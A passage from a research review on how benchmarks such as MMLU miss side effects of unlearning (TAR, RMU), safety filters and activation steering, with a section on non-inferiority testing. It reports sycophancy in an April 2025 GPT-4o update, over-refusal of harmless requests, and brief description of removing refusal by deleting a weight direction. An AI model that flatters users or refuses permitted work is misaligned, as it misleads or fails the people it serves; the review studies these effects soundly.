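| RMU with adversarial training | 57.5 | 46.7 | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 15.3 | 34.5 |

GradDiff and the adversarially trained version of RMU scored almost the same on the altered questions when they only had to choose a letter, and GradDiff chose the correct one nearly half the time. But GradDiff's written answers had no overlap with the correct ones. Ling and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave to the complete correct answer. The average natural logarithm of that probability was −3.5 for the unaltered model and −673 for GradDiff, which correspond to probabilities of about 3% and about 10⁻²⁹².

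The overlap score is crude. The unaltered model scored only 15, probably because a correct answer in different or longer words shares little text with the reference answer. This flaw is unlikely to explain a score of zero, but it makes the tiny difference between RMU and the unaltered model very weak evidence. RMU lost 8.5 points on the same kind of question in multiple-choice form, so Ling and colleagues could have missed that damage if they had used only the written test.

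The two formats can also give conflicting results on whether unlearning worked. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut a small Qwen model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%. The model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the method mostly steers the model towards refusing and leaves the underlying facts in place. If the method also made the model refuse harmless requests, a letter-scored MMLU would be just as unlikely to show it.

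In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), by contrast, forgetting carried over from structured questions to 50 open-ended ones. But that experiment covered one model and one method. It also measured the probability of the target answer, so it doesn't show whether the model could still write properly.

Some researchers now test writing quality separately. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, has a language model grade answers for fluency because accuracy alone does not capture damage to writing well. Under most methods, fluency declined with more rounds of unlearning. The grade does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so it can detect a breakdown in writing but not a loss of knowledge.

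A model can also lose a lot of knowledge related to the topic it was made to forget and still pass tests of general knowledge and fluency. In one of Peleg and colleagues' experiments, GradDiff raised a Mistral model's MMLU score slightly, from 65.3% to 65.9%. The model's answers scored 52.6% in a quality comparison with the unaltered model's, where 50% would be a tie. Yet its average on the retention questions, which were chosen for their relation to the forgotten topic, fell from 58.5% to 40.5%.

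### What TAR's first evaluation reported

The most detailed case of damage that MMLU understated concerns TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It is an unlearning method for models that anyone can download, meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model even if somebody trains it further. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) say in the abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR does this "while preserving benign capabilities".

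Tamirisa and colleagues based that claim mostly on MMLU. They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in separate versions for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The biosecurity version's MMLU score fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, and the average loss across the three versions was 10.6 points. They openly reported this as a trade-off. With RMU, the same model kept a score of 65.8% in the biosecurity setting, but RMU was much less resistant to further training.

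They left out the MMLU subjects related to each dangerous domain. This avoids the problem in the law experiment, where an intended loss counted against the method. But it also removes the questions closest to the forget set, where collateral damage tends to be worst. Under the same rule, RMU's evaluation would not have shown the collapse in virology, even in the subject scores.

The paper includes a test of written conversation, MT-Bench, but only for a different version of TAR that makes refusals harder to remove. That model's score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues described its benign capabilities as largely preserved and left the full impact to future work. For the models that had unlearned weapons knowledge, they also checked economics, again with MMLU questions, so none of the reported capability scores required these models to write anything.

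### Seven benchmarks instead of one

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran a wider set of tests on two released versions of the biosecurity model. They repeated each test five times:

| Test | What the model has to do | Unaltered | TAR version 1 | TAR version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose a letter | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
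| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH | Solve harder mathematics problems | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH | Reason through 23 kinds of difficult task | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Give truthful, informative answers | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Hold a conversation | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Version 1 kept 85% of its MMLU score but only 2% of its GSM8K score. Part of this gap comes from guessing, which earns about 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on GSM8K. But even after subtracting chance, the MMLU score fell only from 40.7 points to 30.7, a loss of about a quarter, while the model lost nearly all its ability to solve school mathematics problems.

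Qi and colleagues attribute the collapse to nonsensical output. On a GSM8K problem about how much a woman named Janet earns from selling duck eggs, Version 2's reply began "Janet lays 16" and then turned into fragments of words and computer code.

The scoring rules may have exaggerated some of the losses. On GSM8K, an answer counts only if it follows four hash signs, as in the prompt's worked examples, and BBH has a similar rule. A correct solution in another format would score zero. The outputs that Qi and colleagues print have far worse problems than formatting, but they print only one from each test, so it is unclear how often formatting lowered the scores.

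MMLU scores did fall in the cases so far where written output broke down, by about 7 points for SCRUB and GradDiff, 10 for TAR and 13 for LLMU. These losses were large enough that anybody who saw them should have looked further. But a reader could easily take a 10-point loss to mean that the model had become somewhat less knowledgeable, when it often couldn't finish a sentence.

Adding one written test might not have solved the problem either. Version 1 scored 5.6 out of 10 for conversation but only 1.5% on school mathematics. If Tamirisa and colleagues had run MT-Bench on this model, they would have seen a moderate loss much like that of their refusal model.

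### Lost ability or fragile ability?

The strength of TAR's side effects also depended on a detail of the prompt. Llama models have a special marker for the beginning of a text, which evaluation software may or may not put in front of the question. Qi and colleagues tested version 2 both ways:

| Prompt | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the marker | 55.0 | 24.9 | 21.1 | 31.6 | 2.3 |
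| With the marker | 54.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The unaltered model's scores differed by at most about six percentage points between the two formats, and by only 0.1 on MT-Bench.

A score of zero does not prove that an ability has gone. With the marker, version 2 seems unable to program at all. Without it, the same model solves about a fifth of the problems, so it must still have some of the ability. Another prompt format might recover more. Part of the loss that Qi and colleagues measured therefore comes from the model's sensitivity to prompt format.

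But fragility can't explain the whole drop in scores, at least in the two formats tested. The main results use the better score from the two formats for each test, which favors TAR. Even so, version 2 solved 21.1% of the programming problems, compared with 54.7% for the unaltered model. Its GSM8K and MATH scores stayed below 5% in both formats.

Picking the better format for each test also gives the model a better set of scores than any user could reproduce. Including the marker improves conversation but brings reasoning and programming scores close to zero, while the conversation score without it is 2.3. MMLU scores differ by only 0.3 points between the two formats, so they reveal neither this conflict nor the model's sensitivity to the format.

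### Removing biology from the retain set

TAR's two versions are also useful to compare because they differ mainly in the training retain set. After the first release, Tamirisa and colleagues found that this set contained a lot of material from the forget set, so training preserved some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings.

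The cleaning improved unlearning. Qi and colleagues found that version 1 scored low on the biosecurity questions only when they were presented in certain ways, while version 2 scored near chance in every format they tried.

To see what this had cost, they had GPT-4o write 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. They then used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how fluent the answers were. The measure is *perplexity*, which is high when each successive piece of text is hard to predict from what came before:

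perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each piece of the answer. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely continuations at every step. The unaltered model's answers had a perplexity of 3.8, version 1's had 5.0 and version 2's had 16.4. When asked to define enzymes, version 2 produced fragments of code and characters from several alphabets, then the number 1 repeatedly.

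The figure of 16.4 comes from the format in which version 2 did best. In the other three formats that Qi and colleagues tried, its perplexity was between 45 and 92, while the unaltered model's never exceeded 6.

Perplexity can also mislead, because fluent but wrong answers and repetitive answers both score well. In one format, version 1 scored 2.4 and the unaltered model 5.8 (lower is better), but this doesn't show that version 1 wrote better answers about biology. The measure is more convincing for version 2, whose printed answers are unreadable.

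The damage to harmless biology is less surprising given TAR's forget set. Tamirisa and colleagues used a general biology dataset and passages that a language model had labelled as cellular biology, and kept their hazardous biology text for testing. The training objective therefore pushed the model to lose a good deal of ordinary biology, and the contaminated retain set had probably been helping the model keep some of it.

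Only one model of each version was released, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance in training. Version 2 also did much better than version 1 at reasoning and programming, which the removal of biology text doesn't obviously explain. The two versions were 0.7 points apart on MMLU, so a developer who compared them on that score alone would have missed both the improvement in programming and the garbled biology.

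### Compliance with harmful requests

TAR also weakened safety outside the domain it was meant to protect. Qi and colleagues tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply on a five-point scale. The unaltered model's replies received the worst rating on 4.3% of the instructions, compared with 29.9% for version 1 and 18.8% for version 2. On a second benchmark, with 450 harmful instructions in 45 categories, the rate of harmful replies was 22.2% for the unaltered model, 58.3% for version 1 and 32.2% for version 2. These figures, too, come from whichever prompt format was more favourable to the model.

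Qi and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the other results, since the model also lost many other things it had learned. An intervention against one danger had made the model more willing to help with others. Tamirisa and colleagues could not have detected this with the two benchmarks they relied on for this model, because MMLU contains no harmful requests and WMDP measures only whether a model knows the answers to its questions.

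## Which side effects of safety training and steering do common metrics miss?

Researchers usually check safety training with two separate sets of questions. They use harmful requests to test whether the model refuses when it should, and ordinary tasks, such as MMLU questions, to test whether it is still useful. A set of harmful requests was enough to detect TAR's increased compliance with such requests.

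But some harmless requests look dangerous. A programmer may ask how to kill a Python process, and a security consultant may ask how criminals use stolen passwords. Neither set contains many such requests, although a model that has learned to refuse is especially likely to mistakenly refuse them.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal tests fill this gap. XSTest contains safe prompts that share words or topics with unsafe ones, including the question about the Python process. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that seem toxic, across categories such as violence, privacy and deception. Its harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, contains the prompts closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

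Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, explain why ordinary tasks can't replace these tests. Ordinary tasks rarely trigger a model's safety mechanism, so a lower score on them mostly reflects other side effects, such as forgotten knowledge. Harmful requests do trigger it, but a helpful answer to them would itself be harmful, so usefulness has no clear meaning there. Measuring how much the mechanism reduces usefulness requires prompts that trigger it but still deserve a helpful answer.

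They also tested whether the side effects are equally large for speakers of different languages. They compared four large open models with copies whose refusal had been removed by deleting a single direction from the weights, the one that best separates the model's internal activity on harmful prompts from its activity on harmless ones. Both versions answered 300 over-refusal prompts in English and in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai translations. GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more helpful, and saw each pair in both orders.

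The *safety cost* is the rate at which the judge prefers the version without refusals, with a tie counting as half. At 50%, the two versions are equally helpful. This table shows how many percentage points higher the cost was outside English, averaged over the five languages:

| Model | Over-refusal prompts | Over-refusal prompts, answers of similar length | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
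| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | not given |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | not given |

The last column, which covers 300 ordinary instructions, is the most useful for choosing tests. On these instructions, Qwen2.5's gap disappears and Gemma's shrinks by two thirds. A developer who tested usefulness only on such instructions would have concluded that Qwen2.5 treats all six languages alike. Yoon and colleagues generated answers to the ordinary instructions with all four models, but their table covers only the two with a clear gap.

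The abstract's claim that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost" is too strong. The gap is clear in two models, close to zero in a third and reversed in the fourth, Qwen3. The authors attribute the reversal to a safety mechanism that fails to engage outside English. The evidence for this is thin, because the safety-trained Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English, which is within the range of 3.5% to 10.2% for the other languages.

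Gemma's "cost" from safety training was about 17% in English and averaged 37% in other languages. Both figures are below 50%, so in every language the judge preferred the safety-trained version more often than the version with refusal removed. Gemma's average on ordinary English tests fell from 75.6 to 73.2 when refusal was removed, so the removal may have slightly damaged the comparison model. The difference between languages is therefore better evidence of a side effect than the "cost" in any one language.

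To check the method without removing refusal from a model, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Both versions saw the same 60,000 training examples, plus 20,000 more that were English safety data for one and ordinary multilingual instructions for the other. The measured side effect was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The larger Qwen3 model showed the same reversed gap, with a larger side effect in English, which is good support for the measurement. The check doesn't reproduce the larger side effect for non-English speakers, since the Qwen3 family never showed one.

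### Answers that comply but help less

Counting refusals would also have missed much of the gap. On OR-Bench, safety training added one refusal per 100 answers from Qwen2.5 in both English and Korean, but the safety cost was 18.8% in English and 28.0% in Korean. On the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, however, refusals tracked the safety cost closely.

When both versions answered, a second judge model labelled the reasons for preferring one answer. The most common reasons were that it was more practical or covered more of the question. A safety-trained model can therefore respond to every harmless request, and so get a perfect score on a metric that counts refusals, while leaving out steps or examples it would otherwise have given.

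Judges that compare answers can favor longer ones even when they aren't more helpful, so the table includes a comparison of answers of similar length. The gap was about 30% smaller in that comparison. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, also rated about 100 pairs in their own language. When neither the person nor the judge called a tie, they chose the same winner in 88% to 93% of cases. That is reassuring for those three languages, although one annotator per language is very few.

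### What is the refusal rate a rate of?

A model's false-refusal rate depends heavily on which requests it is tested on. The safety-trained Gemma refused 1% of the English OR-Bench prompts, 15% of XSTest and 22% of OR-Bench-Hard. All three sets contain only harmless requests, so each figure is a correct false-refusal rate.

Developers of deployed systems often measure refusals as a share of all user traffic. Anthropic's researchers did this for their constitutional classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that the filters raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later system.

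These rates are low because most people never ask about anything close to a weapon. For people who do, the rate can be far higher:

refusal rate in a group = overall rate × (group's share of refusals ÷ group's share of traffic)

Suppose that the overall rate of false refusals is 0.05%, that biology questions make up 0.1% of traffic, and that 80% of the false refusals are of biology questions. Then the filter blocks 0.05% × (80 ÷ 0.1) = 40% of harmless biology questions. If biology were 1% of traffic, the filter would block 4% of them. These shares are invented, but they show why a biologist can't learn much from the overall rate. The same arithmetic applies to security researchers and a filter against cyberattacks.

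A company can use the overall rate to see how many of its users' requests a filter will interrupt, which an over-refusal benchmark can't show because nobody knows how often its prompts occur in real use. But the overall rate can be low even if the filter makes the model nearly useless to a small profession. The company could rule this out only by measuring the rate for that group separately.

The group can also be a language community. If nine tenths of a service's users write in English and the false refusal rate doubles in all other languages, the overall rate rises by only a tenth, assuming all groups started with equal rates.

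### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Over-refusal has established tests, but in April 2025 OpenAI released a model with a serious side effect that none of its release tests tracked.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

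Before release, offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of its release evaluations tracked it. The company released the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

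Here a common metric made the side effect look like an improvement. People often enjoy agreement and praise, so scores on a test of whether users like a model can rise as the model becomes more sycophantic. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

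On OpenAI's account, this was a blind spot and not selective outcome reporting in the strict sense, because there was no sycophancy score to omit. The testers' unease is harder to classify because it was evidence of a side effect, but it wasn't quantified, and the company gave more weight to outcomes that were.

### What happens when researchers test many behaviours

Activation steering is a good place to look for unexpected side effects, because it is cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times. In its simplest form, it changes the internal activity *h* to

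*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The direction *v* is often the model's average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus its average activation on prompts that don't. The number α sets the steering strength.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three small models. They steered to remove refusals, to reduce hallucination (made-up or unsupported statements) and to reduce social bias, then looked for changes across 18 datasets. They summarised the unintended changes in one area as *entanglement*:

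entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also discards their direction. A method that improves honesty by ten points gets the same entanglement score as one that reduces it by ten. Siu and colleagues restored the signs in an appendix. Of the 990 differences outside the steered areas, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero.

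Harmful changes made up 60% of the changes that weren't zero but 84.3% of the squared total, so they were typically larger than the beneficial ones. The original score is therefore a reasonable guide to damage overall. It can still mislead in a particular area, as these results for removing refusals show. The figures are percentage points, averaged across models and methods:

| Area tested | Entanglement | Harmful part | Beneficial part | Harmful share of squared total |
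|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 92% |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 30% |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 72% |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 88% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 93% |

In honesty and misconceptions, the harmful part of the entanglement was 3.6 and the beneficial part was 5.5. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 6.6. Most of the entanglement was improvement, so a reader who took 6.6 as a measure of damage would get the direction of the main effect wrong.

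Reasoning, the measure closest to the usual capability benchmarks, changed least. A paper that tested only reasoning would have reported a change of about one point and missed a 13-point change in social behaviour. Sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking worsened most consistently. The evidence on social behaviours is somewhat weaker than the rest because each test has only about 110 prompts and relies on a language model's judgement.

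Before testing the interventions, Siu and colleagues also discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. But the settings that passed still had large effects on social behaviour, so stability on ordinary instructions is poor evidence that nothing else has changed.

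Some side effects have no agreed good direction. Steering to reduce hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across models, the shifts ranged from 25% rightward to 28% leftward. The signed analysis sensibly excludes political views, since calling either shift an improvement would be a political judgement. A developer would still want to know that reducing hallucination had changed the model's political answers.

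Even this broad set of tests scores refusal only on harmful prompts, and none of its 18 datasets measures over-refusal. The researchers steered refusal downwards, as an attacker would. They didn't steer it upwards because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything. That finding is itself an over-refusal result, and a developer who wanted a safer model would need to know how far refusal can be steered upwards before the model over-refuses.

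### A map of 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each behaviour affects every other one. Their list of 67 behaviours includes concision, initiative, thoroughness and the detection of harmful intent. They could reliably steer about 50 of these in each of three models.

For each steered behaviour, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. The prompts came from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a change in behaviour is visible only where that behaviour can occur. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. The side effect of behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is the average slope of *j*'s score as the strength of *i* increases, multiplied by the width of the tested range.

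Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically detectable link after a correction for testing thousands of pairs, or an average of 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median detectable effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. In the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, and steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

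These 30 effects aren't independent, because about 64% of the variation in the matrix followed one pattern, in which answers became longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer. Many entries are also neither good nor bad. For example, few people would call it collateral damage if steering towards thoroughness made answers less concise. The counts therefore measure how widely an intervention's effects spread rather than how much damage it does.

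Side effects between two behaviours often depend on which one is steered. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering either behaviour detectably affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

The angle between two steering directions is a popular but unreliable substitute for more testing. Researchers sometimes treat a small overlap as a sign that one direction won't affect the other. But the angle is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it can't predict when the two have opposite effects on each other. In the matrix, this similarity explained at most 23% of the variation, and overlap with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. A steering vector that looks unrelated to refusal may therefore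 still weaken it.

Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects from ordinary text that the model had produced without steering. They fitted a linear map *W* that predicts how activity at one layer of the network carries forward to a later layer, and a probe *r*<sub>j</sub> that recognises behaviour *j* at the later layer. The forecast is

predicted effect of *i* on *j* = ⟨*W* *v*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub>⟩

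Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting size, and a simple average of how much each behaviour had changed under other interventions was better at identifying the largest effects. Forecasts like these could help a developer decide which extra tests to run, but they are too inaccurate to replace them.

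The main weakness of the matrix is the language model used as the judge. A second judge model's scores agreed closely with the first's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on individual scores. But when people rated answers without knowing how the model had been steered, their ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours. The two judge models may score a behaviour such as "initiative" by similar criteria that differ from people's. The broad finding that steering has widespread side effects is more reliable than any single entry in the matrix.

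### Does steering beat a prompt?

Methods are hard to compare on a long list of side effects, so researchers often combine the results into one score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test suite called SteerScope. It compares 23 methods, including activation steering, further training and a plain written instruction, for making two small Gemma models bring a chosen concept into their answers.

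The suite has 11 side-effect metrics, which cover fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and false refusals. For each metric, *d* is the loss compared with the unsteered model, as a fraction of the metric's range. An improvement makes *d* negative. The composite score is the plain average:

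composite side effect = (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *d*<sub>11</sub>) ÷ 11

Any activation steering method that produced stronger expression of the concept than the written instruction also had a worse composite score. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the composite score by 0.12, an average loss of 12 percentage points per metric.

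A-PSR had scored higher than prompting on AxBench, an older benchmark that checks only two side effects, relevance and fluency, and combines them with concept expression. On the wider panel, A-PSR still has the stronger effect, but it no longer looks like a clear improvement. Someone who needs a very strong effect might still choose it, especially since its strength, unlike a prompt's, is adjustable.

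English tests also understated some side effects. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation on the smaller model in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The steered concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but answers lost more relevance with 11 of 13 methods. With DiffMean, a simple method that adds the difference between two averages, the loss grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points out of 2. With the written instruction, the loss grew only from 0.11 to 0.20.

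### How much depends on the weights?

Equal weights are a choice, and a different choice could in principle reverse the result. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and recalculated the composite for each. They counted how often the written instruction remained *undominated*, meaning that no other method had both a stronger effect and a lower composite side effect:

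| Random weights | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The result barely depends on the weights unless someone cares about only a few of the metrics, and even then it usually holds. This is a much better check than most composite scores get, and it makes it unlikely that the main conclusion came from a lucky choice of weights.

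However, the check covers only where the written instruction ranks. The order of the other methods could change a good deal, because the individual metrics rank them differently. The false-refusal ranking differed most. It correlated weakly or negatively with the rankings from most other metrics, so a method that does well on knowledge and fluency may do badly on false refusal.

With equal weights, that disagreement barely shows in the composite score. If a method made the model refuse an extra 22% of harmless requests and changed nothing else, its composite score would be 0.22 ÷ 11 = 0.02, which looks negligible. If the method also reduced compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points, the score would be zero. A method that only makes the model more reluctant to answer could therefore appear to have no side effects.

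Entanglement has the opposite problem, because squaring prevents gains from offsetting losses but counts both as damage. Composite endpoints in medicine raise similar difficulties.

No set of weights can reveal a change in sycophancy, because SteerScope doesn't measure it.

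## How large a loss can "no significant drop" conceal?

A test that measures the right side effect can still miss it if the test has too few questions. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe the same problem in a medical trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Yet their 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well, included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

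"Not significant" means only that chance could easily produce a difference as large as the one observed if the true difference were zero. The true difference may still be large. If an intervention damages a model, a smaller test is less likely to show a significant drop, so a researcher who hopes to report "no significant drop" has a reason to run a small test.

### Reversing the burden of proof

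A non-inferiority test removes that incentive. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing changed, and the data have to refute it. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is unacceptable. The two hypotheses look like this in the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's guidance for companies:

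assumed until refuted: *C* − *T* ≥ *M*

to be shown: *C* − *T* < *M*

In a drug trial, *C* is the effect of the established drug and *T* is the effect of the new one. For a safety intervention, *C* would be the unaltered model's score and *T* the altered model's. *M* is the non-inferiority margin, which the researchers fix in advance. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss, *C* − *T*, and claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies below *M*. If the true loss is *M* or more, they will wrongly claim non-inferiority at most 2.5% of the time. A small test gives a wide interval that usually extends to *M* or beyond, so researchers who want to claim non-inferiority have to run a large enough test.

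If a change in either direction matters, as with a shift in political answers, the interval has to lie between −*M* and +*M*, which makes this an equivalence test.

These invented results show how the two approaches can disagree. The margin is 2 points, and 10% of answers changed between right and wrong:

| Questions | Observed loss | 95% interval for the loss | Significant drop? | Loss shown to be under 2 points? |
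|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 2.4 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.4 | Yes | No |
| 14,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

A paper could describe either of the first two results as "no significant drop", but only the second supports a claim that the model stayed about the same. The last row shows a real but tolerable drop.

The first row seems to be the usual situation, at least in research on compressed models, which are cheaper copies meant to work as well as the original. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) analysed 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In about 71% of them, the data neither showed a significant difference nor established that the difference was less than 2 points. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original.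 No margin had been declared in advance for any of them, and ten contained no number, only words such as "negligible".

### How wide is the interval?

The width depends on the number of questions and on whether the researcher compares the models question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. If both models score about *p* on *n* questions and the researcher treats the two runs as independent, the interval is

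observed loss ± 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 2,000 questions and 60% accuracy, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is ±3.0 points, so an observed loss of 2.9 points would not be significant, even though the true loss could be nearly 6 points.

But the two models usually answer the same questions, and they agree on most of them. Those agreements add no noise to the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that only the flips matter, meaning the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If *f* is the share of questions that flip in either direction, the paired interval is

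observed loss ± 1.96 × √(*f* ÷ *n*)

This is very slightly too wide when there is a real loss, because the exact formula subtracts the square of the loss from *f*. The next table compares the two intervals at a flip rate of 10%:

| Test | Treated as independent | Paired, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 questions at 60% | ±3.0 | ±1.4 |
| All 14,042 MMLU questions at 58% | ±1.2 | ±0.5 |
| 166 virology questions at 50% | ±10.8 | ±4.8 |

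Pairing more than halves the interval without requiring more questions. Kübler and colleagues used it to test a setting that stores part of a model's working memory less precisely. The model's score fell by only 0.79 points over about 25,000 questions, but by the paired test, a result that bad had roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of occurring if nothing had changed. A rule of thumb that ignores losses under 2 points would have passed this model.

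A reader who has only two average scores can't calculate the flip rate, so they have to use the wider interval. With that interval, RMU's measured one-point loss on MMLU might reflect a true loss of zero. If the reader had the individual answers and the flip rate were 10%, the loss would be clearly greater than zero and clearly smaller than 2 points.

The virology row is more worrying. If a method lowered the virology score by about 9 points, a third of RMU's drop, its authors could truthfully report no significant drop by treating the runs as independent.

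Flips also reveal changes that cancel out in the score. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right.

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, but some tests have grouped questions, such as a reading test with many questions about each passage. On one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Evaluation retain sets are often grouped this way. RWKU's 11,379 neighbour questions relate to only 200 celebrities, so they provide less evidence than 11,379 unrelated questions would. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for grouped data.

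Singh also turns the paired formula around to find how many questions a test needs:

*n* = 6.18 × *f* ÷ *M*²

At the 14% flip rate typical for MMLU in the compression data, an evaluation needs 2,164 questions to support a 2-point margin and four times as many to support a 1-point margin. The 166 virology questions could support a margin of about 7 points.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are calculated for a true loss of zero and a 90% interval. The 95% interval that drug regulators expect would need about a quarter more questions. Singh presents the numbers as sizes for an equivalence test, but the 80% chance of passing applies to a non-inferiority test. The chance of passing an equivalence test is only about 60%, because the interval can cross the margin at either end. An intervention that flips more answers than compression does would also need a larger test.

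### How small is small enough?

The margin depends on how much loss the model's users can accept, so no formula can supply it. The EMA, the European drug regulator, asks for a clinical justification in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). If no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters, it wants researchers to say so rather than choose a margin because they can achieve it. It also strongly discourages setting a margin after the data are in, since nobody can then show that the results didn't influence the choice.

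Both points have caused problems in recent papers on AI models. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used a preregistered 2-point margin, chosen because it was the smallest that 2,000 questions could resolve. The EMA warns about margins chosen because they are achievable, as this one was, though the paper is open about the choice and recommends a smaller margin where errors would be serious. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activity, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known. All five intervals fell inside that margin, and the paper rightly labels the analysis exploratory.

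A wide margin can also allow sizable differences to be called "equivalent". In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models showed statistically significant gaps of up to 4.8 points between the languages. The paper calls the two languages practically equivalent because the gaps fell within its 10-point margin.

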